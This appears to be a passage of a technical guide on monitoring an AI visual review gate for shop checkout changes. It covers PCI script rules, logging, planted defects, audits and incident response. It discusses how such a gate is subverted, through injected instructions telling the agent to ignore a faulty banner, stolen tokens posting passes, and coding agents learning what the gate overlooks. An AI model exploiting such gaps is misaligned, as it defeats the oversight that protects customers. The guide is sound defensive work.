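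The altered script seems to have bypassed Safe's release process. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that attackers tricked one of Safe's developers and took over his computer. They stole temporary login tokens for Safe's account at Amazon Web Services, which hosted the site, and worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid standing out. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that they placed the altered file directly in the storage from which browsers loaded the interface. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) says that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the interface's source code.

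There was no pull request or preview for a gate to inspect. Monitoring screenshots of the live site would have shown a working wallet, because the script only acted on Bybit's payments. Even a screenshot from a Bybit employee's computer would probably have shown the intended transfer, although the employee was approving something else.

The altered file was also online for only about 47 hours. The investigators' report, quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), puts the replacement at 15:29 UTC on 19 February and the theft at 14:13 on 21 February. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft. A file check that ran once a week at a random time would have had about a 28% chance of running while the altered file was online.

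The table compares the faults in the three cases.

| Fault | What a visual gate would have seen | Did it go through the release process? | Check that could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's repeated requests | Very probably a normal dashboard | Yes | Count of requests per page |
| Card details in British Airways' logs | A normal booking page | Yes | Search of the live logs after a test order |
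| Altered script at British Airways | A normal payment page | No | Comparison of served files with released files |
| Altered script at Safe | A normal wallet page | Apparently not | Frequent comparison of served files with released files |

Even a gate that never wrongly approved a change would have missed the last two, because nobody submitted them for approval. A team therefore can't count on an accurate gate to protect its payment page.

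### What the card rules require for page scripts

A payment page often loads scripts from several companies, for purposes such as advertising, visitor statistics or customer chat. Any of these scripts may be able to read what customers type. The companies can also change their scripts without a pull request from the shop. A conference presentation hosted by the PCI Security Standards Council lists this bypass of change management among the reasons to secure the scripts.

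The Council publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments. Version 4.0.1 was the current one in June 2026, when the Council began work on its successor by inviting comments, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments*. Two of its requirements deal with scripts on payment pages:

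- Requirement 6.4.3 covers prevention. The business must confirm that each script is authorised, assure its integrity, and keep an inventory with a written reason for each script.
- Requirement 11.6.1 covers detection. A mechanism must alert staff to unauthorised changes in the scripts and in security-related headers, which are instructions that the server sends to the browser along with the page. It must examine the page as the customer's browser receives it, at least weekly or at an interval that the business has justified in a risk analysis.

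A visual gate before release can't satisfy the second requirement, because a preview isn't the page that customers receive. The gate's pipeline can help with the first by listing the scripts that the preview loads and blocking the change if one is missing from the inventory. If a developer adds a chat tool to the checkout, somebody then has to write down why it is needed.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) explains both requirements but adds none of its own (Malone, 2025, *New Information Supplement*). It distinguishes two ways of stealing card details. In silent skimming, which happened at British Airways, customers notice nothing. In double-entry skimming, customers type their details into a false form, see an error, and then type them again into the real form. Screenshots of the live page could reveal the false form, and businesses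 tend to discover double-entry attacks sooner than silent ones.

The scripts a shop must manage depend on who provides the payment form. If another company supplies the form in an embedded frame, that company is responsible for the scripts inside the frame, and the shop is responsible for those on the surrounding page. If the whole shop runs as a single page that never fully reloads, scripts from the product pages stay active during payment, so the rules cover every view that could affect the form.

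The rules are less clear for some other shops. One self-assessment form, SAQ A, omits both requirements, but a merchant that uses it for an online shop must confirm that its site isn't open to attacks through scripts. The guidance is contradictory for shops that use a script to send customers to another company's payment page. One passage applies the requirements to such scripts, but a later one exempts shops that redirect customers this way. The Council doesn't enforce the standard, so the shop should ask its bank which reading it accepts. Checking the script takes little work in either case.

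### Integrity hashes and content security policy

An integrity hash is a digest of a script, included in the page that loads it. The browser calculates the digest of the file it receives and refuses to run the script if the two differ. This works well for scripts that rarely change but is impractical for one that its supplier updates every few days, because each update would stop the script from running until the shop changed the hash.

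The browser also doesn't notify the shop when it blocks something. If a supplier updates a payment script without warning, the checkout could stop working without triggering an alert in the shop's own monitoring. Regular test purchases on the live site would reveal the failure.

Rivas and colleagues conclude that putting each script's expected hash in the page that loads it would have prevented the Bybit theft if the thieves could change only the script files. They add this condition because an attacker who can edit the page can replace the hash along with the script.

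A content security policy, which the server sends with the page, can restrict the addresses that scripts load from and that the page sends data to. A strict policy might have stopped British Airways' page from sending card details to BAways.com, unless the attacker had changed the policy too. It would probably have done little for Safe, because the altered file came from the usual address and the swap happened inside the interface.

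That difference reflects a general limit in the Council's guidance. By itself, a policy based on addresses can't detect changes to an approved script unless the script contacts a forbidden address. But the policy can report violations, which makes up for some of the lack of reporting from integrity hashes. A shop should use both, with hashes for its own scripts and a policy for the whole page.

The guidance also covers monitoring the payment page while customers use it. A script in every customer's browser monitors what the other scripts actually do, but it adds another script to the page and can slow the page or conflict with other scripts. An outside browser that goes through the checkout at intervals adds nothing to the page, but it can have trouble with logins and tests that block bots, and it checks the page only during its visits.

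### Comparing served files with released files

After a release, a separate program downloads the scripts from the shop's public address, calculates their digests and compares them with the digests that the deployment program checked before the last approved release. Any difference means that somebody changed a file outside the pipeline or that the pipeline failed to record a release.

This check would have found the altered scripts at both British Airways and Safe if it had run while they were online. It doesn't require analyzing what a script does. A file that attacks one customer and behaves normally for everyone else still has a different digest, whoever downloads it.

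How often the check runs determines how long an altered file can go unnoticed. A weekly check would have limited the British Airways skimming to seven days instead of 15, if someone had responded at once. It would probably have missed the altered file at Safe. Downloading a few dozen files every five minutes takes few computing resources, so a shop has no good reason to check only once a week, the minimum under the card rules.

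The program needs its own account on a different service from the website. At Safe, the attackers controlled the hosting account, so they might have been able to switch off a monitor in the same account. The program should also download from several locations, because large sites keep copies on many servers and one copy may differ from the rest.

The check can miss an altered file if an attacker who controls the server sends it only to chosen customers and gives everyone else the original. It also can't verify scripts from other companies, because the shop's release record has no digest for them. The program can only report that such a script has changed since yesterday, and someone then has to find out whether the supplier meant to change it.

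### Versions that only some users get

Companies also show different pages to different customers on purpose. A shop might show a new checkout page to 5% of visitors, or offer a payment method in only one country. Developers often control this with a feature flag, a setting that turns part of the program on or off without a new release.

The gate checks only the version of the page that its test customer gets. Suppose the discount field is behind a flag that is off by default. The screenshots match their baselines, and the gate approves the page even though nobody has seen it with the field showing. A week later, a manager turns on the flag, and guests on phones can no longer see the total, although no file has changed and every digest still matches.

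The shop should therefore treat turning on a flag as a change that needs its own review. Eight flags already give 256 combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical, but the pipeline can capture the combination that is live today and the one the shop plans to turn on next. If the shop tests two designs against each other, the agent needs to check both, preferably in the same run so that it can compare the prices.

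### Where data goes and what the server charges

The pipeline records every network request during a test purchase to check where forms send data. The test customer's address contains an invented street name that appears nowhere else, and the test fails if a request to any server outside an approved list contains that name. A malicious script could encode the name to hide it, so the test should also fail when the page contacts any unlisted server.

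A preview and the live site usually have different addresses, so the list needs a version for each. The shop should repeat the test on the live site after release, because a wrong production setting could send the form to the wrong place even if the preview was correct.

A customer can alter anything in their own browser, so the server should calculate the total from the products and discount code the browser sends. If the server accepts a total from the browser instead, a customer could pay any amount they liked, and every screenshot would still look right. An automated test can send a total that is too low and confirm that the server ignores or refuses it.

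After each test purchase, the pipeline should also compare the total on the page, the total in the shop's records and the amount the payment company charged. Suppose the page shows $45 after a discount, but the payment company charges $50. An agent that checked only whether the page total fell would approve the change. Ordinary code is safer than a vision model for this comparison, because the model could misread a digit.

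A check outside the interface can still work when the interface shows false information. Rivas and colleagues report that Safe has since changed its server to reject a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match it. They also suggest that Bybit could have used an internal service to compare each transaction with fixed rules. If a wallet normally sends money to one known address, a rule could block any other kind of operation, whatever the screen shows.

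### Keyboard and screen-reader access

Some faults can stop people from using a page but don't appear in an ordinary screenshot, and a sighted customer with a mouse may never notice them. The discount field might have the words "Discount code" inside it but no label in the page's code, so a screen reader may announce only an empty box. A pop-up might open correctly but trap the keyboard, so someone who can't use a mouse can't close it.

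Automated accessibility tests can find missing labels, many cases of poor contrast and some misuse of page elements. They take seconds and give the same result each time, so they belong in the pipeline. But a test that detects a missing description can't easily judge whether an existing one is correct. A photo of a red coat described as "blue shoes" would pass, and so could a form whose fields are all labelled but come up in a confusing order.

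A scripted test can cover more by completing a purchase with the keyboard alone. It presses Tab to reach each field, and fails if it gets stuck or the page doesn't show which element is selected. An agent's ordinary visit to the preview doesn't prove that a customer could do this, because agents that fill in fields through references in the accessibility tree, as in Deschryver's project, can reach fields that the Tab key can't.

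People who use screen readers should still test the checkout before major changes ship. An agent that reads the accessibility tree doesn't have to listen to 40 links before reaching the payment button. It may also guess what a badly named button does from the surrounding code, which a customer can't do.

In the European Union, the loss of this access can be a legal problem as well as a fault. The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive, has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers online shops that sell to consumers in the EU, including their payment and identification functions. Customers must be able to perceive, operate and understand these functions, and the functions must work reliably with assistive technology.

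The Act exempts service businesses with fewer than ten employees if their annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million. Larger businesses can claim an exception where a requirement would be a disproportionate burden, but they have to assess and document this. They must also publish an explanation of how the service meets the requirements. A shop above the size limit should therefore block a release if keyboard users can't reach the discount field, even if every screenshot matches. A clean automated report is useful evidence of care, but it doesn't establish that the shop complies.

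## Watching the gate in use and responding to a wrong approval

Checks on the live site catch faults that bypassed the gate. The team also needs to notice when the gate starts letting faults through, which can happen without anyone at the shop changing it. For example, the model's provider may release an update, or someone may steal a token.

### What to log for each verdict

The record of the discount-code run already contains most of what a reviewer needs on the day, but an investigator who opens it weeks later has different questions.

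| Log entry | What the team can find out later |
|---|---|
| Model version, as the provider reported it for that run | Whether the misses began with an update |
| Versions of the instructions, tolerances and ignored regions | Whether somebody changed the rules, and when |
| Required screens, and the screens the agent judged | Whether the agent ever saw the faulty screen |
| Screenshots, diffs and the agent's full answer | Whether the evidence showed the fault |
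| Commit and digest | Whether customers received the build the agent judged |
| Approving account, and whether its owner saw the agent's verdict first | Whether a person made an independent decision |
| Earlier attempts on the same pull request | Whether the author retried until the change passed |

North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a log of this kind at Rewind, a backup company where an AI reviewer approves low-risk code changes. When an incident report mentions a pull request, Rewind's software checks whether the AI approved it and retrieves the original verdict. A visual gate should be linked to incident reports in the same way, because otherwise someone has to remember to check whether the gate approved the change.

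The log belongs in a separate account where nobody who works on the pipeline can edit or delete entries. The shop should keep entries for longer than any fault is likely to go unnoticed. Customers might complain about a hidden order total within days, but the shop might learn of a pre-ticked consent box only through a dispute months later.

A small program can also compare the log with GitHub every day. If GitHub shows a pass that has no log entry, either the logging failed or somebody posted the pass without running the gate. Few checks on the gate take less work, and this one can expose a stolen token on the day someone uses it.

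### Signals and their innocent explanations

Each of these signals can point to a failing gate, but each also has a harmless cause that looks the same on a chart.

| Signal | Failure it may reveal | Innocent cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate rises for one author or type of change | A coding agent has found what the gate overlooks, or the rules have become laxer | The author has moved to simpler work | Compare changes of the same type |
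| Share of required screens inspected falls | Screenshots are failing, or the agent stops early | The team deleted a page but left it on the list | Look up the missing screens by name |
| People reverse more verdicts | The gate is making more mistakes | A new reviewer is stricter | Have another person judge a sample without seeing the verdicts |
| People reverse almost no verdicts | Reviewers are copying the agent | The changes are easy and the gate is right | Give reviewers planted defects that the gate passed |
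| Repeated runs disagree more often | A new model or prompt is less consistent | A page has new moving content | Repeat the runs on stored screenshots |
| Customers report more defects | The gate is missing more | The shop releases more changes | Count defects per 1,000 approvals |

A pass rate is of little use until the team splits it by type of change. Rewind's AI approved about 40% of pull requests, the top of the company's target range, but North explains that many of these were one-line updates to the version number of an internal library. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had told its developers to double their output. AI-written pull requests there were merged as often as others, although they were larger. According to the paper, this is weak evidence of quality, because once review becomes lenient or automated, the merge rate depends as much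 on the review as on the code.

High agreement with human reviewers can also mislead. Rewind required 90% agreement before it let the AI approve anything, and when people also reviewed a change the AI had approved, they agreed with the AI about 99% of the time. But if only 5% of changes are defective, a gate that approved everything would reach 95% agreement. Rewind's reviewers could also see the AI's verdict on the pull request, which may have influenced their own.

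A drop in the share of screens inspected may be a deliberate way to cut costs. After an author pushes a fix, Rewind's AI by default checks only whether its earlier complaints still apply, which costs about a tenth as much as a full review. A visual gate that did the same would leave the rest of the page unchecked just after a coding agent had edited it. The log should record which kind of check ran.

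Defects found after release are the most direct evidence, but they arrive late and are hard to count. At Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in proportion. Someone looking only at the total would think review had got worse, though the number of incidents per change had barely moved. Counting defects per change can also mislead, because the rate falls when a team adds low-risk changes. If a team adds 1,000 harmless text edits to 1,000 layout changes, its defect rate halves while the layout changes stay as risky as before.

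Small teams also have too few defects to compare. Meta lets developers review some of their own changes with the help of an AI tool. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that developers later reversed 0.33% of these self-reviewed changes, compared with the usual 0.17%, but that Meta attributed no defects to them. Developers may have reversed changes for reasons other than defects, or nobody may have traced the defects back. A team would need about 15,000 changes in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, which would take more than a year at 40 approvals a day.

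### Planting defects every week

The team can get an answer sooner if it keeps submitting planted defects after the gate goes live. Airports have long tested security screeners this way, using software that adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-rays of some passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who caught more of the projected weapons also did better when testers carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted items can measure real performance, at least for people.

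About 100 projected images per screener were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, as long as the average screener caught fewer than 90% of them. With easier images, scores bunch together near the top. The same problem arises with a gate if its planted defects are so obvious that even a much worse model would catch them.

Planted items also have to look ordinary. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well and still miss real weapons.

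To make its planted changes realistic, the shop can take a recent pull request, keep the title, description and working feature, and add one fault. It submits these changes at irregular times, from the kinds of account that normally submit changes, and mixes in some copies with no fault, which also let it measure false blocks. Neither the coding agent nor the QA agent can read the list of planted faults.

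These pull requests go to a separate copy of the repository that has no deployment credentials and no route to production, so nobody can merge one by mistake. The gate there uses the same model, instructions and settings as the real one. Its screenshots must never become baselines, and its results do not count toward the ordinary pass rates.

### Setting the alarm

Suppose the shop plants 20 defects a week and the gate normally misses 5% of them, or one a week on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of exactly k misses in a week is

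C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k defects out of 20. Adding up the chances for four or more misses gives 1.6%. An alarm at four misses would therefore sound falsely about once in 63 weeks. If the miss rate rose to 20%, the same alarm would sound in 59% of weeks. The chance that it stayed silent for three weeks would be 0.41³, or 7%, so it would sound within three weeks 93% of the time.

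| Misses that trigger the alarm | False alarm in a normal week | Alarm in a week when the miss rate is 20% | Alarm within three such weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 79% | 99% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 59% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 37% | 75% |

Four is a reasonable choice for the shop, because at three there would be a false alarm about every three months, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

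The weekly alarm is poor at catching a smaller decline. If the miss rate only doubled to 10%, the alarm would sound in 13% of weeks, with a 68% chance of sounding at least once in eight weeks. Alongside it, the shop can run an alarm on the total over eight weeks, set at 12 misses out of 160. That alarm would catch the same decline 89% of the time, with about the same risk of a false alarm over the period (11%, against 12% for the weekly alarm).

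These calculations hold only if the defects are new each time and on different pages. If the shop reused the same 20 defects every week, a gate that couldn't detect one of them would miss it each time, and the count would hardly vary.

### Why a targeted attack may leave the score unchanged

Planting defects each week shows only whether the gate has become worse in general. If an attacker persuades the agent to excuse one faulty page, the agent can still catch all 20 defects planted that week. If the attacker uses a stolen token to post a pass, the agent never runs on that change, so its score is unaffected.

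Better protection comes from the daily comparison of GitHub with the log, fixed tests whose results text cannot influence, and human review of some of the changes the gate has approved.

### Auditing a random sample

Every day, a program picks some passed changes at random, and a person judges each one from the screenshots and the original request before seeing the agent's verdict. The program should pick the changes after the verdict, so that neither the author nor the agent knows which ones a person will check.

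Suppose the gate approves 40 changes a day and the shop audits two of them. If 1% of approved changes are defective and the auditor recognises every defect, the shop has a 70% chance of finding at least one within 60 days. If it finds none in those 120 audits, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Audits are a useful check on the error rate the shop assumed when it let the gate approve changes.

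Sampled audits are weak against a single malicious change, which has only a 5% chance of being sampled. The shop can reduce this risk by auditing every change to a few critical screens and sampling the rest. North adds a slower check at Rewind, where staff read a sample of the AI's comments each quarter to see whether its judgement has drifted. Rewind's instructions to ignore a type of finding also expire after 90 days unless someone justifies them again. The same rule would also be useful for ignored regions.

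### Releasing to a few customers first

A staged release limits how many customers a wrong approval reaches. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a small share of traffic to the new version (the canary) while the rest stays on the old one (the control). For example, if the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. If the canary does much worse than the control, the system pauses the release and returns everyone to the old version.

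The system has to compare the two versions over the same hours. Comparing sales before and after a release is risky because a holiday or an advertising campaign could hide a fault or look like one.

Google suggests error rates and response times as measures for a web service, but a hidden order total affects neither, so the shop needs to track what customers do. Suppose 2,000 guests a day start a checkout on a phone and 60% of them normally finish. Suppose also that 5% of the 2,000, or 100 guests a day, get the new version.

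- If the banner covers the payment button, nobody can finish. Ten guests in a row would fail to finish by chance only about once in 10,000 times, so a rule that rolls back after ten would act in under two and a half hours. Ten guests would have met the fault, compared with 200 in a full release.
- If the banner covers only the total and completion falls to 50%, the shop needs about 190 guests, or two days, to detect the drop reliably.
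- If a consent box starts ticked, sign-ups rise. A system that looks only for falling numbers would treat the fault as a success, so unexpected rises need an alert too.

Google also advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping ones can distort each other's results. With 40 changes a day, each would get 36 minutes. If the shop combined the day's changes into one release, rolling back a faulty change would also remove the 39 good ones. It makes more sense to stage only the riskier changes. If eight a day affect the checkout, account pages or payments, each can have three hours, which is long enough to catch the covered button but not the hidden total.

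Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases, and they recommend canaries as protection against faulty AI-written code. Canaries work best for faults that affect everyone. If a script attacks only one customer, that customer will probably not be in the canary group, so the comparison of served files is still necessary.

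### When one wrong approval calls for a full response

A gate that works as expected will still pass some defective changes. If it handles 40 changes a day, 5% of them are defective and it misses 5% of those, it will wrongly approve about one every ten days. The team can't shut the gate down each time, so after an ordinary miss it fixes the page, adds the fault to its test set and keeps the gate running.

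The full response is for cases where the shop can no longer trust the gate's other verdicts. These include an alarm from the planted defects, a fault on a screen that always needs a named reviewer, and any pass that the log can't explain. The shop should write these criteria down in advance, and anyone on duty should be able to start the response. The steps, in order, are:

1. Withdraw the gate's authority to approve.
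2. Roll back the faulty change.
3. Preserve the logs.
4. Replace the credentials.
5. Find out when the fault began.
6. Recheck the approvals since then, by tier.
7. Restore trusted baselines.
8. Retest the gate before reinstating it.

Suppose a customer complains that she can't see the order total on her phone. The log shows that the gate passed the change, and the stored screenshot shows a banner covering the total. The log also shows that the agent was using a version of its instructions that the gate's owner never approved. Someone had used the owner's account to add a line telling the agent to ignore the banner.

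### Stopping the damage

The shop first makes every change wait for a person by having the posting program send a failure until a person approves the change. It must not skip the gate's job instead, because GitHub would count the skipped job as a success. Reviewing 40 changes a day at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours, so the shop should postpone those that can wait. If the cause affects only one type of change, it may be enough to stop automatic approval for that type. Adams and colleagues describe how Meta can pause automatic approval for a single use case after a safety incident.

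The rollback should also be narrow at first. Going back 12 days would fix the hidden total but also undo hundreds of sound changes, perhaps including security fixes. The shop reverses only the checkout change and keeps a copy of the faulty build as evidence.

The shop then copies the gate's log, the access records of every account involved and the agent's session recordings to a place the intruder can't reach. CI services often delete old run logs automatically, so this can't wait until the investigation is over. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise teams to protect the integrity of this evidence and record where it came from and what the investigators did. They also note that an anomaly may be harmless, so the shop shouldn't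 accuse the owner just because the edit came from the owner's account.

Replacing credentials one by one can leave attackers with access, as a 2026 attack on Trivy showed. Trivy is an open-source tool that many release pipelines run to check for known security weaknesses. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers took a privileged token from the project in late February. Aqua, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and then replaced credentials, but some old ones still worked. The attackers used these to publish malicious versions on 19 March, and they published more three days after Aqua contained that attack.

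Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* reports that Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. Replacing them took a few days, during which an attacker with a working token could have copied the new secrets. The shop should therefore cancel every credential that the owner's account or the pipeline could reach, confirm that each old one fails, and only then issue new ones. If the investigation had shown an accident, such as a bad model update, the shop could skip this step.

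### Rechecking 480 approvals

The log shows that the unapproved instructions first appeared 12 days ago. At 40 approvals a day, the shop has 480 to recheck.

Without the version numbers, the shop could search for the date by testing old copies of the gate's settings on its planted defects. It would start with the copy from six days ago, then keep halving the remaining period. Four rounds would cover 12 days. This method finds only faults in the settings, and it works only if the provider still offers the old model.

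The intruder may also have had access to the account for longer than 12 days. In the Trivy attack, the first malicious release came about three weeks after the token was stolen. Affected pipelines seemed to work normally because the real scan still ran after the malicious code. Nelson and colleagues warn that teams underestimate an incident if they examine only the known targets. If the owner's access records show a strange login five days before the edit, the shop has another 200 approvals to recheck.

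A quick first step is to compare the 360 screenshots of today's live shop with the baselines from before the edit, which shows the combined visible effect of all 480 changes. This should find most of the visible faults that customers face now. It won't find invisible faults, faults on screens that the pipeline doesn't capture, or faults that somebody has since repaired but that may have harmed customers first.

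The shop then reviews the individual changes, starting with the strictest tier. Each review takes ten minutes. The numbers per tier are invented.

| Approval tier | Approvals in 12 days | What people recheck | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reviewer | 12 | All | 2 hours |
| Agent and a person | 84 | All, by someone other than the original approver | 14 hours |
| Agent, with later checks | 144 | All | 24 hours |
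| Agent alone | 240 | A random 60 | 10 hours |
| Total | 480 | 300 | 50 hours |

Rechecking all 240 changes would take 80 hours. If the 60 sampled changes are sound, as many as ten of the 240 could still be faulty. That would be tolerable for help-page wording if the gate had failed by accident, but it is less tolerable here because someone tampered with the gate on purpose, and the sample has only a 25% chance of including a single planted change. The shop should also run all 240 through the gate again with the approved instructions and have a person look at every change whose verdict differs.

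Changes in the two stricter tiers need rechecking even though a person approved them, because that person may have copied the agent's verdict. The log records whether they saw the verdict before approving the change.

Some incidents also create a duty to tell people outside the company. Nelson and colleagues advise companies to follow their contracts and the notification laws that apply to their sector, their location and their customers' locations. A price hidden by mistake may not trigger any of these requirements. If the recheck finds a script that copied card details, the shop will probably have to notify regulators, its bank and the affected customers, some of them by a deadline. It should therefore call a lawyer immediately, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

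### Restoring the baselines and reinstating the gate

Every wrong approval in those 12 days may have become a baseline. If the shop repaired only the checkout page, later comparisons would pass the other faults and could flag their repair as a regression. The shop therefore restores all the baselines from before the edit, then adds the newer screenshots one at a time as people approve them in the recheck.

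The old baselines need checking too, because the intruder may have altered them. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for tampering before using them. After the Trivy attack, Aqua Security deleted the altered version labels or pointed them back to commits it had verified. The shop can compare its stored baselines with digests in the log, which the pipeline's accounts can't edit.

Tolerances and ignored regions need the same treatment. Some tools automatically ignore a difference that keeps appearing in approved builds, so they may now be ignoring a fault that the gate passed for 12 days.

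Before the gate can approve anything again, it has to catch the fault it passed and several variants that its developers haven't used to adjust the instructions. It also has to repeat the full test with planted defects and a silent run beside human reviewers. The gate then regains authority one tier at a time, starting with help pages. Product-page layout follows after the gate has gone the 60 days its tier requires without a costly escape. Adams and colleagues report that Meta permanently blocks some automation instructions that caused incidents. Similarly, the shop could reasonably keep a person reviewing every checkout change, whatever the new test results.
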